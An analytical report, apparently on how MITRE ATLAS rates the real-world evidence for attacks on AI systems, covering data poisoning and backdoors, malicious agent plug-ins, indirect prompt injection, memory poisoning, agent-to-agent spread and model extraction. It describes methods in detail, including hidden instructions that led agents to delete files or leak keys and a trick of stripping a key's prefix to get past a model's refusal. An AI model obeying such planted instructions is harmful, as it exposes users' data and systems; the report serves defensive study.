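Other attacks extract information by querying a model. Real incidents have involved copying a model's abilities through its answers, but two attacks on the privacy of training data, Infer Training Data Membership and Invert AI Model, are rated only Feasible. These low ratings are weak evidence of safety, because a person whose medical record an attacker had identified in a training set would have no way of knowing.

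Evasion is easier to investigate than poisoning because the defender may still have the input. Norton's researchers could look at the altered logos and see which model had failed. Someone investigating a poisoned model may have no comparable evidence.

### Why poisoning would leave little trace

Suppose an attacker publishes 250 web pages in January. A developer copies them in March, trains a model over the summer and releases it in the autumn. The attacker deletes the pages long before first using the trigger the following year. The developer may still have a copy of the data, but a company that downloaded the finished model never had one.

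Training also leaves no record of which document caused which behaviour, because every document changes the weights slightly and the changes mix together. Researchers can estimate which documents influenced an answer most, but for large models the methods require a lot of computation and give approximate results. The cleanest test is to retrain the model without the suspected documents, which also takes a lot of computation and requires someone to suspect the right documents first.

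Poisoning is also hard to recognise from its symptoms, because language models state false facts and write insecure code even without it. If a poisoned model recommends a weak encryption method, its developer will probably record an ordinary error and train the model to stop. A backdoor is even harder to recognise because investigators won't see the bad behaviour unless their prompt contains the trigger.

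All this makes people less likely to notice an attack or recognise it as one, which are the first two steps in recording it. A handful of poisonings could have succeeded without appearing in the present record. In the obvious cases that did come to light, Tay and VirusTotal, the delay was short or the attacker was clumsy.

### Cheaper routes for attackers

The rival explanation is that hardly anyone poisons models because other attacks pay better. An attacker who poisons a model may wait a year to find out whether it worked, can't choose who will use the model, and still needs a way to profit from it, whereas a stolen password works the same day. These drawbacks matter more than the price of the poison, since $60 is nothing to a criminal gang.

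Attackers' behavior after getting into AI systems supports this view. From September 2023, unknown attackers exploited exposed clusters of computers running Ray, a program for large AI workloads, for at least seven months. The researchers who discovered the campaign valued the compromised machines at nearly $1 billion. Some of these attackers could probably have tampered with models or data, but in its summary MITRE mentions only that they used the victims' computing power and stole information. Other criminals stole logins for cloud-hosted language models and resold access, which could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. The people who uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face in 2025 also used malware rather than altering the models' weights.

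This evidence is skewed toward attacks that are easy to notice. An intruder who mines cryptocurrency on someone else's computers runs up a large bill, whereas one who changes a few hundred training examples doesn't. Detected attackers will therefore look uninterested in poisoning even if some undetected ones are interested. The argument also fits criminals better than intelligence services or propagandists, who can wait and may not need to make money.

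Some kinds of evidence would help to tell the explanations apart:

| Evidence | If attacks happen but stay hidden | If attackers prefer cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of old training sets for planted documents and for content that changed after a domain was sold | Some deliberate poison turns up | Very little turns up |
| Criminals' tools, adverts and messages seized by police | Offers or plans for poisoning | Mostly stolen logins, malware and fraud |
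| Intrusions where investigators check the training data against a clean copy | Unexplained changes to the data | Data left alone |
| Harmless test poison that developers publish on the web and then look for in their own models | Much of it gets through unnoticed | Doesn't settle the matter, since it measures defences and not intentions |

Searches of old training sets would be the most informative, because they don't depend on a backdoor working or on anyone noticing its effects. They could also find failed attempts, which incident reports almost never include. A search that found nothing would be less conclusive for poison written to look like normal text.

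On present evidence, easier methods of attack probably explain most of the shortage of incidents, at least among ordinary criminals. Attackers vary in skill, and if many were poisoning models, some should have been as careless as the person who uploaded ransomware samples with identical compile times. This suggests there haven't been many attempts, but we can't rule out a few careful ones, and those are where a backdoor would be most dangerous.

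## Evidence on attacks through agents' tools, plug-ins and settings

An attacker who takes control of an AI agent can use it straight away, for example to send a company's files to an outside address. Attacking agents should therefore appeal more to ordinary criminals than poisoning models does, and researchers have shown many ways to do it. But few real attacks are on record, and in the best-documented one the attacker didn't have to fool a model.

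### The parts of an agent

An agent that answers a shop's customer email, for example, might call tools to read the inbox, look up orders and send replies. Some of these tools are plug-ins that outside developers publish as MCP servers or as "skills" (packages of instructions and code). The agent holds a password or key for each service it uses. Its configuration sets its instructions, its tools and which actions need a person's approval. It may run in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. It may also receive messages from other agents, such as one that handles refunds.

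In July 2026 MITRE rated the main techniques for attacking these parts as follows:

| Part | What the attacker does | Technique | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Gets the agent to use a tool for the attacker's purposes | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Demonstrated |
| Tools that can send data | Gets the victim's data out through a tool | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized |
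| Tools that can delete data | Destroys files through a tool | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized |
| Plug-ins | Puts malicious text or code into a tool | AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Realized |
| Stored credentials | Reads keys from the agent's settings | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated |
| Configuration | Changes the agent's instructions or turns off its safety settings | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated |
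| Sandbox | Gets out of the sandbox and onto the computer | Escape to Host | Demonstrated |
| Messages from other agents | Makes a prompt copy itself into an agent's output | LLM Prompt Self-Replication (the closest entry) | Demonstrated |

Two of these ratings seem inconsistent, because if someone has really stolen data by invoking an agent's tool, tool invocation should be rated Realized too. The theft that best fits the description explains the difference.

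### Malicious plug-ins

An unknown attacker published a working MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public index of software packages. It let agents send email through Postmark, an email service for companies. After the package passed 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a new version that secretly copied the attacker on every email sent through it, by adding an address to the BCC line. The security company Koi reported the theft in September 2025.

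Agents called the tool for ordinary reasons, and its code stole the emails without the attacker instructing any agent. The case therefore supports a Realized rating for exfiltration but not for tool invocation. Like the PyTorch compromise, the attack would have worked on any program that sent email through the package. MITRE confirms that the attacker got emails but doesn't give the number of victims. Downloads are not a reliable measure of that number, since one company's automated systems may download the same package many times.

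At the end of July 2026 MITRE divided AI Agent Tool Poisoning into three sub-techniques, and each has a different evidence level:

- **Implementation (Realized):** the tool's code does something harmful, as in the Postmark case. The model doesn't have to follow any malicious instruction.
- **Definition and Instructions (Demonstrated):** the attacker hides instructions in the description that an agent reads to learn what a tool does. In April 2025 Invariant Labs wrote a description that made an agent read files containing credentials and paste their contents into one of the tool's inputs. When the tool ran, its server received them.
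- **Runtime Response (Feasible):** the tool works normally but mixes instructions for the agent into its results.

So the only version with a known incident uses ordinary malicious code, which matches the evidence on model files. Poisoned descriptions could be more dangerous. An agent often reads the descriptions of all its tools at once, so one malicious description can change how it uses the other tools, even if it never calls the malicious one. The user may see only part of the description when approving the tool.

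### Turning an agent's own tools against its user

There is good evidence that researchers can misuse legitimate tools in commercial products. In August 2025 SafeBreach published an attack on Google's Gemini assistant that began with a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read instructions hidden in the event's title. An ordinary reply from the user, such as "Thanks", then triggered them. In different versions of the attack, Gemini deleted calendar events, controlled the user's windows and boiler, and streamed video from the user's device to a Zoom meeting.

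A tool may also have a software flaw that an attacker can reach through the model. Microsoft's researchers found that a search tool in Semantic Kernel, the company's framework for building agents, ran part of its input as code. A single prompt could start a program on the computer hosting the agent. Another team found 20 flaws across 11 frameworks that let an attacker run code, and showed that prompt injection could exploit them in applications on the public internet.

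ATLAS includes two attempts to destroy data through an agent. In October 2024 the security company HiddenLayer put hidden instructions in a PDF file and asked Claude's computer-use agent to work with it. The agent ran a command that deleted the test machine's file system. MITRE marks this attempt as an exercise.

The other attempt was hostile but failed. In July 2025 someone used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon released the altered version four days later. The code was meant to start an agent with its confirmation prompts turned off and instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but a syntax error stopped it from running. ATLAS lists this as an incident, and it is probably the basis for the Realized rating of Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation. If so, the rating shows that somebody wanted to use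 an agent this way, while the best evidence that the attack works comes from HiddenLayer.

### Credentials, settings and sandboxes

Agents need keys for the services they use, and MITRE notes that developers often leave these keys in poorly protected files for convenience. In June 2025 Backslash Security tried to steal keys from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, by asking it to fetch a web page through an MCP tool. Instructions hidden in the page's title led Cursor to prepare a command that would send its own settings files, including the keys, to the researchers' server. Cursor asks for approval before it runs such a command, so a careful user could have stopped the attack, but the researchers had encoded the command, which made it harder to recognise as harmful.

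Changing an agent's settings can have a wider effect than stealing its keys, because the change applies to everything the agent does afterwards. Developers share settings called "rules files", which tell coding assistants how to write code. In one exercise, researchers used invisible characters to hide instructions in such a file. The assistant inserted a link to the researchers' script into the web pages it wrote, without telling the user. The hidden instructions would have spread to any project the file was copied into.

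A sandbox restricts only the tools that run inside it. Anthropic offers a version of its Claude Code agent that works on GitHub projects, where strangers can post comments. The agent's commands ran in a sandbox without access to secrets, but its file-reading tool ran outside it. Microsoft's researchers planted instructions to read the file listing the program's environment variables, and the agent found Anthropic's secret key there. The researchers also told the agent to remove the key's standard prefix, which got it past both Claude's refusal to reveal keys and GitHub's automatic check for them. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it six days later.

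None of the main techniques for credentials, settings or sandboxes is rated Realized. Attackers may not have used them, but attacks using the credential and settings techniques would also be easy to miss. A stolen key works the same wherever it came from, so a victim who finds strange charges on an account may never learn that the attacker copied the key from an agent. MITRE could also file a known theft under a different technique. In the Amazon Q case, the attacker took the token from the settings of a software build system, and MITRE filed that step under Unsecured Credentials, an older entry that was already Realized.

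### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw, which began as ClawdBot, takes its owner's requests through messaging apps and became popular in January 2026. The report that MITRE published on 9 February covers four attacks on it:

| Date in 2026 | Researcher | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Jamieson O'Reilly | Found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet. Some gave access to keys for other services, and at least one let O'Reilly take full control of the container the agent ran in. |
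| 26 January | Jamieson O'Reilly | Published a skill with hidden instructions on the public registry for OpenClaw skills. It made users' agents contact O'Reilly's server. |
| 1 February | DepthFirst | Built a link that stole a login token when the user clicked it, turned off the agent's confirmation prompts and ran commands outside the container. |
| 3 February | HiddenLayer | Built a web page that made the agent run a script. The script added lasting instructions to the agent's future prompts, so that an attacker could keep sending it commands. |

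The ATLAS file marks all four as exercises. The skill is the closest to an incident, because the people who installed it hadn't volunteered for a test. O'Reilly recorded 16 users running it in the first eight hours, and used the access only to warn them. MITRE also reports more than 4,000 downloads in an hour, but links this figure to weaknesses in the registry that can make a skill look more trustworthy than it is. The 16 users are therefore the better measure of the attack's reach. They are strong evidence that people will install a malicious skill, but they don't show that a criminal had tried to publish one.

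Researchers carried out all four attacks, and O'Reilly, DepthFirst and HiddenLayer are the only people known to have used the techniques in these cases. MITRE's descriptions of the investigation make this easy to miss. The report calls the attacks "critical incidents", and Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, writes that the team identified techniques "that adversaries rely on".

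### Where the OpenClaw ratings came from

The report lists 14 techniques that could affect OpenClaw. MITRE rates three of them Realized: supply-chain compromise through AI software, supply-chain compromise through a model, and exfiltration through an agent's tools. It rates the other 11 Demonstrated, including drive-by attacks from web pages, prompt injection, memory poisoning, credential theft, changes to the agent's settings and escape from the sandbox.

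Since the four cases are exercises, they can't have produced the three Realized ratings. MITRE explains that all the techniques had been "either demonstrated or realized elsewhere in the wild". In other words, it took the ratings from attacks on other systems. That is reasonable for a product only a few weeks old, which has hardly had time to build up incidents of its own. How useful a borrowed rating is depends on how closely the earlier attack resembles the new risk:

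- **Exfiltration through tools** is a close match. The Postmark attacker also stole data through an agent's tool.
- **Supply-chain compromise through AI software** is a fair match. The table applies it to OpenClaw's skills, which people install from a public registry much as they install Python packages. In February ATLAS had no separate entry for agent tools, which MITRE added on 30 March.
- **Supply-chain compromise through a model** is a poor match. The risk in the table is that OpenClaw uses a language model without checking how its developer trained it or made it safe. The clearest real attacks through shared models put malware in the model file, and none of the four OpenClaw cases involved a tampered model.

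The report also describes seven techniques as new and "unique to OpenClaw", which is hard to reconcile with evidence from elsewhere. MITRE probably meant they were new to ATLAS. Several entries from that time, such as Malicious Link and Escape to Host, have long-standing counterparts in ATT&CK.

Some of the ratings were too low even when the report came out. The table gives prompt injection a single rating of Demonstrated, covering the direct, indirect and triggered kinds, but ATLAS had included an incident of direct injection since December 2025, the malware with instructions for AI scanners. Data destruction through tools was also rated Demonstrated, although MITRE had added the Amazon Q incident ten days before the report came out. Both direct injection and data destruction were rated Realized by July. A reader who ranked techniques by the February table would have placed these two too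 low because of how MITRE updates its ratings, not because attackers had changed their behaviour.

### Testing maturity as a proxy

MITRE uses the investigation to judge which attacks are most likely. It looks at which techniques appear most often in the four cases, and it also uses maturity as a proxy for likelihood.

Ranking techniques by maturity gives different results from counting how often they appear in the four exercises. The exercises most often used direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration, none of which had a Realized rating in the February table. The Realized techniques involved supply chains and exfiltration. Maturity is the better guide, since a Realized rating at least requires a real attacker, while the counts mainly show what one independent researcher and two security companies chose to test in ten days. But maturity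 can't rank the 11 techniques rated Demonstrated against each other, and those make up most of the table.

In its entry for publishing poisoned agent tools (AML.T0115.002), MITRE names OpenClaw's registry as a place where attackers may distribute them. It cites an OpenSourceMalware report on real attacks, "ClawdBot Skills Just Ganked Your Crypto", about skills that stole cryptocurrency. The report uses OpenClaw's original name, so it probably dates from around the time of the investigation.

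The maturity rating was a useful guide here. The table rated the route through third-party skills Realized, and criminals did use it. Someone going by frequency in the four cases would have worried more about prompt injection. But this is only one comparison, and attacks through skills are also easier to detect, which favours the same result. Anyone can download the skills in a public registry and check them for malware, whereas a malicious web page may affect a single user's agent without anyone else seeing it.

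The malicious skills also show that counting case studies isn't enough. ATLAS had no case study of them by July 2026, so searching it for incidents involving OpenClaw would have found nothing. Between January and July 2026, MITRE added 23 case studies: 19 exercises and four incidents. Only two of the incidents, Postmark and Amazon Q, concern agents' tools or plug-ins, and both happened in 2025.

Even if MITRE writes up the skills, they may not count as AI Agent Tool Poisoning. That entry excludes packages that deliver ordinary malware without interfering with the tool's intended function, so a skill that installs password-stealing malware might belong under Malicious Package instead. The distinction is sensible for choosing a defence, but it makes the number of "agent attacks" depend partly on how an analyst classifies them.

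### Two counts of public reports

The *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, by the French security company Intrinsec, sorts 36 publicly reported cases of attacks on companies' language models into 12 groups. Sixteen cases come from research and 20 from real incidents. The largest groups are tool abuse and supply-chain attacks, with six cases each, and Intrinsec concludes that these seem to be the most important current risks.

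| Type of attack | Research cases | Real incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain and platform | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Tool and agent abuse | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Running up costs or hijacking a model | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The lead is small, and reclassifying a single case could change the order. Tool abuse has no more real incidents than hijacking, in which attackers use a victim's model for their own purposes. Intrinsec chose the cases as illustrations from the reports it considered most outstanding and relevant, so the count reflects which attacks get attention at least as much as which are common. The count does support the view that real attackers have moved beyond chatbots to the software around them. Intrinsec also points out that much of the harm to companies comes from ordinary methods, such as phishing and stolen accounts, combined with AI features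 that have access to too much data.

A larger share of research appears in the work of Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. They argue that prompt injection has become a way to deliver a kind of malware, and divide an attack into seven stages:

1. Getting instructions into the model's input
2. Getting past the model's safety rules
3. Finding out what the system can reach
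4. Staying in the system
5. Receiving new commands from the attacker
6. Spreading to other systems or users
7. Doing the intended harm

The paper covers 36 cases, 21 of them from 2025 and January 2026. Fifteen of those 21 went through four or five stages, and the rest went through fewer. The abstract also gives the number 21, but as the count of attacks from all years with at least four stages. The paper's breakdown by year puts that count at 22.

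Brodt and colleagues don't name a real adversary for any of the 21 recent cases. ATLAS lists at least three of them as exercises (EchoLeak, the Gemini calendar attack and the ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT). The paper's abstract describes the full set as "studies and real-world incidents affecting production LLM systems". That is fair if "real-world" refers to the products, since most of the cases involved systems that people were using, but the paper is not evidence of 21 criminal attacks.

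The demonstrations have become more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 (58%) in 2024 and 15 of 21 (71%) since then. The number of these longer attacks roughly doubled between the last two periods, mostly because the collection included more cases. Products had also gained more memory and tools, which gave researchers more to exploit. Seven of the 21 recent cases targeted coding assistants, which can run code and often have access to valuable keys.

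Some of these attacks would have been cheap. Researchers showed that an attacker could buy an expired web address for $5 and use it to receive customer data from Salesforce's Agentforce, because the system still trusted the address. A low price makes real use more plausible, but as with the $60 attack on training data, it isn't evidence that anyone has carried out the attack.

### MCP and remote tools

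ATLAS covers MCP better than a search of its technique names would suggest. MITRE mentions the protocol in the descriptions of AI Agent Tool, AI Agent Tool Poisoning and AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation. Three case studies also involve MCP: the thefts through Postmark, Backslash's exercise with Cursor and Invariant Labs' poisoned description. MITRE treats MCP as one way to connect a tool, so it files an attack through an MCP server under the same technique as one through a skill. This seems right, because the techniques will still apply if developers move to another protocol.

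There is less evidence of attacks through remote MCP servers, which run on someone else's computers. The Postmark attacker published a package, so researchers could download it and find the added line of code. Users of a remote server never receive its code. The operator can change what the server does without users installing an update, and could make it behave differently for one customer. Invariant Labs showed that a remote tool can steal credentials, but the only MCP incident among the case studies MITRE added in 2026 involved a package that people could inspect.

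### Attacks that pass between agents

Evidence is scarcest for attacks in which one agent passes malicious instructions to another. Of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues collected, 11 included some kind of spread, but in most of these the attacker moved to another application or gained more permissions. Only four spread from agent to agent:

- **Morris II (March 2024):** a prompt in an email made an email assistant copy the prompt into its outgoing messages.
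- **Prompt Infection (October 2024):** a prompt passed between agents that were working together.
- **AgentHopper (December 2025):** a prompt spread between coding agents through shared code repositories.
- **ZombieAgent (January 2026):** a malicious email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the victim's mailbox, and it could then send the same instructions to those contacts.

All four were demonstrations. Three of them used email or code repositories, which people already monitor for older kinds of malware. Prompt Infection is the only one that tested a group of agents passing work to each other, a setup a company might use.

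MITRE ATLAS's techniques for agents' tools, settings and memory don't include one for messages from another agent. LLM Prompt Self-Replication comes closest, but it requires the prompt to copy itself, which many attacks wouldn't need to do. For example, an attacker who had taken over a shop's email agent could use it to send the shop's refund agent a false message that a manager had approved a payment. An analyst would probably file this under indirect prompt injection, which makes no distinction between a message from a trusted agent and text on a stranger's web page. Cisco's complaint that ATLAS neglects multi-agent systems is therefore fair on this point.

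Such an attack would also be hard to reconstruct. The refund agent would have followed its normal procedure, using its own account and a tool it was allowed to use. If the shop recorded payments but not the messages between its agents, the theft would look like a mistake by the refund agent.

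## How some demonstrated attacks came to be recorded in real use

Memory poisoning, indirect prompt injection and model extraction all started as research, and there is now public evidence of each in real use. The delay ranged from under two years to more than nine. Its length depends partly on what counts as real use, because people often used these attacks for purposes other than those the researchers had demonstrated.

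### Memory poisoning

OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024. By May the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way to plant false entries in it, which he described in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*. After reading content he had prepared, ChatGPT recorded its user as a 102-year-old who believed the Earth was flat. In September he planted an instruction that made ChatGPT's Mac application send the user's later conversations to his server.

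MITRE added memory poisoning to ATLAS on 30 September 2025, as AML.T0080.000. In the ZombieAgent attack, which MITRE dates to the same month, researchers at the security company Radware planted entries in ChatGPT's memory. These entries made ChatGPT save sensitive information from later conversations and carry out the instructions in a particular email from the attacker.

In its OpenClaw report of 9 February 2026, MITRE rated memory poisoning as "Demonstrated". It noted that OpenClaw stored text from web pages the same way as its user's commands, with no trust levels or expiry date.

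The next day, Microsoft reported that businesses were already trying the technique. Its security researchers had spent 60 days looking at links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found over 50 different prompts meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries.

These attempts use links that can open an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot with text already in the prompt box. A company puts such a link behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". When a reader clicks it, the assistant opens with a prompt to summarize the page and, for example, remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may still favour the company weeks later.

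One of the 31 companies sold security products. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including the CiteMET software package, that generate these buttons for any website.

The links are strong evidence of intent, because each one contains the instruction in plain text. There is much less evidence that they worked. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer worked. Microsoft also published a search query that an organisation can use to identify employees who clicked such a link.

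Whether this makes memory poisoning Realized depends mainly on whether the companies involved count as threat actors. The definition requires a threat actor, and Microsoft says every case involved "real companies, not hackers or scammers". The assistants were AI-enabled systems in everyday use, and the lack of proven success doesn't rule the cases out, because MITRE has accepted failed attacks as incidents, such as the sabotage of Amazon Q.

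MITRE has included ordinary companies in that category at least once. It names three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, as the actors in an incident involving Anthropic's Claude. A business that hides an instruction from readers in order to change what their assistants recommend is acting against those readers, even if it is otherwise an ordinary business. On that reading, the technique meets the definition of Realized.

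The July 2026 file still rates the technique Demonstrated, and none of the 16 case studies that MITRE added between the end of March and the end of July covers Microsoft's findings. That rating could mislead readers by suggesting that only researchers have tried the technique. Realized could also mislead, because all of Microsoft's cases were promotional, and readers might think that criminals steal data through an assistant's memory, as Rehberger and Radware did in their tests.

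The promotional version was also unusually easy to find because email security software already inspects links, and these links contained words like "remember" and "trusted source". An instruction hidden in a shared document would be much harder to detect, so someone may have used memory poisoning for theft before February 2026 without anyone noticing.

### Indirect prompt injection

Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. It is hard to say when real use began, because people soon started hiding instructions in their own content for various reasons. Palo Alto Networks mentions job applicants who hid "hire me" prompts in their CVs, website owners who wanted to keep AI scrapers away, and academics who wanted good reviews for their papers.

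The academic cases can be firmly dated to July 2025, when the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions to AI tools, such as telling them to give only positive reviews. The authors had something to gain, and some reviewers do use AI models. If this counts as real use, it was reported 29 months after the first paper on the attack.

A more clearly criminal case followed in December 2025, when Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team detected a web page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden text meant for an AI system that checks advertisements. The text was written to look like new system instructions, with the word "APPROVED" repeated and a claim that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement.

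Unit 42 published the details in March 2026. It counted 24 separate injection attempts on one version of the page. The scammers set some text to a font size of zero, placed some outside the visible part of the page, and encoded some so that it appeared only after the page had loaded. They also repeated the instruction in several languages in case a filter checked only English. This effort makes the case convincing, because somebody running a real scam evidently expected an AI reviewer and thought it was worth trying to fool.

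Palo Alto Networks calls this the first reported real-world injection designed to get past an AI advertisement checker. It was not the first real-world use of indirect prompt injection, since the company itself lists earlier cases. The company knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an advertisement checker in use.

Unit 42 describes 12 more cases from live websites. One page has instructions for an agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another promotes a fake betting site as the only trusted source. A third has a request to print the word "cabbage" five million times, which looks more like a protest against AI scrapers than an attack.

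Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%). Destroying data came second (14.2%). Unit 42 rates that aim as critical, but it bases severity on what the prompt's author intended because it has little information about which prompts work. A web page containing the line "delete your database" therefore counts as critical even if no agent with database access ever visits it.

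In April 2026 Google and the security company Forcepoint each reported finding such prompts too. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Three companies have now found the prompts independently, so there is little doubt that people are planting them, but how often an agent obeys one is still unknown.

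MITRE rates LLM Prompt Injection Realized but its Indirect sub-technique only Demonstrated, partly because of how it classified one case. It filed the 2025 malware sample with instructions for AI scanners under the Direct sub-technique, which covers someone who injects prompts "as a user of the LLM". But a scanner reads the malware as a file to examine, so the instructions arrive inside content, as they do on a web page. If MITRE had filed the case under Indirect, that sub-technique would presumably be rated Realized too.

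### Model extraction

Model extraction means copying a model by sending it queries and studying the answers. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that this can be done inexpensively by copying models hosted on Amazon and BigML services.

For the simplest models, the attack is school algebra. A logistic regression model, which might predict whether someone will repay a loan, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

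p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b)))

The attacker chooses the inputs x and sees p, but doesn't know the weights w or the constant b. Rearranging gives:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

Each query therefore gives one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. If the service reports exact probabilities, an attacker can copy a model with 20 inputs in 21 queries.

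Nobody can copy a large language model this way, because it has far too many weights and usually returns only text. A competitor can instead collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a method called distillation. The new model has different weights but picks up some of the original's abilities. MITRE's entry, Extract AI Model, also covers distillation, since it describes using a victim model's outputs to train a separate model that mimics the victim.

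Reports of real use go back to 2024. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface that year. The first detailed figures came on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries. MITRE added the case to ATLAS as an incident five weeks later.

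The US government then took up the accusation, as reported in April in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a much fuller version in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. They say the six have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. They also describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which relay queries to hide their origin from a model's provider.

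Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap models from their own large ones, and the three agencies call it "legitimate and useful" in the advisory. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, saying that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

The agencies' complaint is that the six Chinese companies broke the providers' terms of use and evaded their restrictions. Distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't answer the complaint about access, because a company distilling its own model doesn't need thousands of accounts or a hidden route to it. People can reasonably disagree about whether this should count as an attack, a breach of contract or aggressive competition. MITRE labelled the Claude case an incident.

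This evidence has an advantage over most evidence about attacks on AI, because every query passes through the provider's computers. Anthropic could count accounts and queries, while the victim of a poisoned model may have no similar records. But outsiders can't inspect the providers' records, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse.

The advisory also gets at least one date wrong. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until the end of September 2025. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory's smaller details, though it doesn't undermine the whole accusation.

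It is also unclear how much the distillation achieved. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' model development, but they infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which don't show how much any model improved. There is good evidence that companies used American models' answers on a large scale, but less evidence that they obtained anything close to a copy of those models.

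### Techniques studied for a decade without an incident

Research on membership inference is about as old as research on model extraction. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, first released in 2016, Reza Shokri and colleagues inferred whether a record had been in a model's training data. They trained stand-in models on data they controlled, so they knew which records were in each model's training set. They then trained a classifier to tell from a model's output whether a record had been in its training data, and applied it to the target model.

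In 2015 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues used model inversion to reconstruct recognisable pictures of people's faces from a face-recognition model, working from a person's name and the model's confidence scores.

MITRE rates both techniques Feasible. One likely reason for the lack of incidents is that the attacks offer little profit. An attacker using membership inference must already have the record in question and learns only whether the model was trained on it. That can reveal something private, for example if everyone in the training set has a certain disease, but thieves usually have easier ways to get medical information.

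The attack can also be unreliable. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues found that it barely beat random guessing in most tests, partly because large language models train on so much text and see most of it only about once.

The history of model extraction shows that a long period without recorded incidents doesn't prove an attack can be ignored. For years, an attacker could gain little by copying a small classifier through its interface. Then language models became expensive to build, and their answers became valuable training data for competitors. Membership inference could similarly become more attractive if, for example, companies start selling access to models trained on the records of a single hospital or law firm.

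### Why averaging the known delays misleads

A defender might want to know how long a newly demonstrated attack usually takes to reach real use. The histories above give these delays:

| Technique | First demonstration | First credible real use | Delay | Rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 months | Demonstrated |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | July 2025 | 29 months | Demonstrated |
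| Model extraction | August 2016 | February 2026 | 114 months | Realized |
| Membership inference | October 2016 | None known | Over 10 years so far | Feasible |
| Model inversion | October 2015 | None known | Over 11 years so far | Feasible |

The dates in the third column are judgements about what counts as real use. Indirect prompt injection took 34 months to go from demonstration to recorded real use if only the December 2025 scam counts, and model extraction took about eight years if the 2024 reports about DeepSeek are enough evidence.

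The median of the three known delays, 29 months, understates the typical delay because it leaves out the two techniques with no recorded real use yet, which are the slowest in the table. Any average of completed delays has this bias, because a technique enters the calculation only once someone has used it. The bias is worst for a new field, where there has only been time to observe short delays.

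Statisticians have the same problem when some patients in a survival study are still alive when it ends. A standard solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which counts each case for as long as it was observed.

In an invented example of five techniques, three had their first incidents 6, 12 and 30 months after they were first demonstrated. The other two have had none after 24 and 60 months. The median of the three observed delays is 12 months.

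The Kaplan-Meier method goes through the five times in order. At each incident, it takes the share of techniques that got past that point, out of those still waiting just before it, and multiplies these shares together. In symbols, the estimated share with no incident by time t is:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

The product covers every incident time up to t. At each time, dᵢ is the number of techniques that had their first incident, and nᵢ is the number that still had no incident just before it.

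| Month | What happened | Still waiting just before | Calculation | Estimated share with no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Incident | 5 | 1 × 4/5 | 80% |
| 12 | Incident | 4 | 0.8 × 3/4 | 60% |
| 24 | Observation ends, no incident | 3 | No change | 60% |
| 30 | Incident | 2 | 0.6 × 1/2 | 30% |
| 60 | Observation ends, no incident | 1 | No change | 30% |

The median is 30 months, the first time at which the share falls to 50% or below. That is two and a half times the figure from the completed delays alone. The technique observed for 24 months affects the result even though it had no incident, because it counts among those still waiting at 6 and 12 months. It drops out when its observation ends because its later outcome is unknown.

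If the third technique had also had no recorded real-world use at 30 months, the share of techniques without one would never have fallen below 60%, and there would be no median to report. Averaging only the completed delays, 6 and 12 months, would have given 9 months.

Five techniques are too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error of the 30% figure is about 24 percentage points (by Greenwood's formula), so the true share of techniques still not recorded in real use after 30 months could easily be above half.

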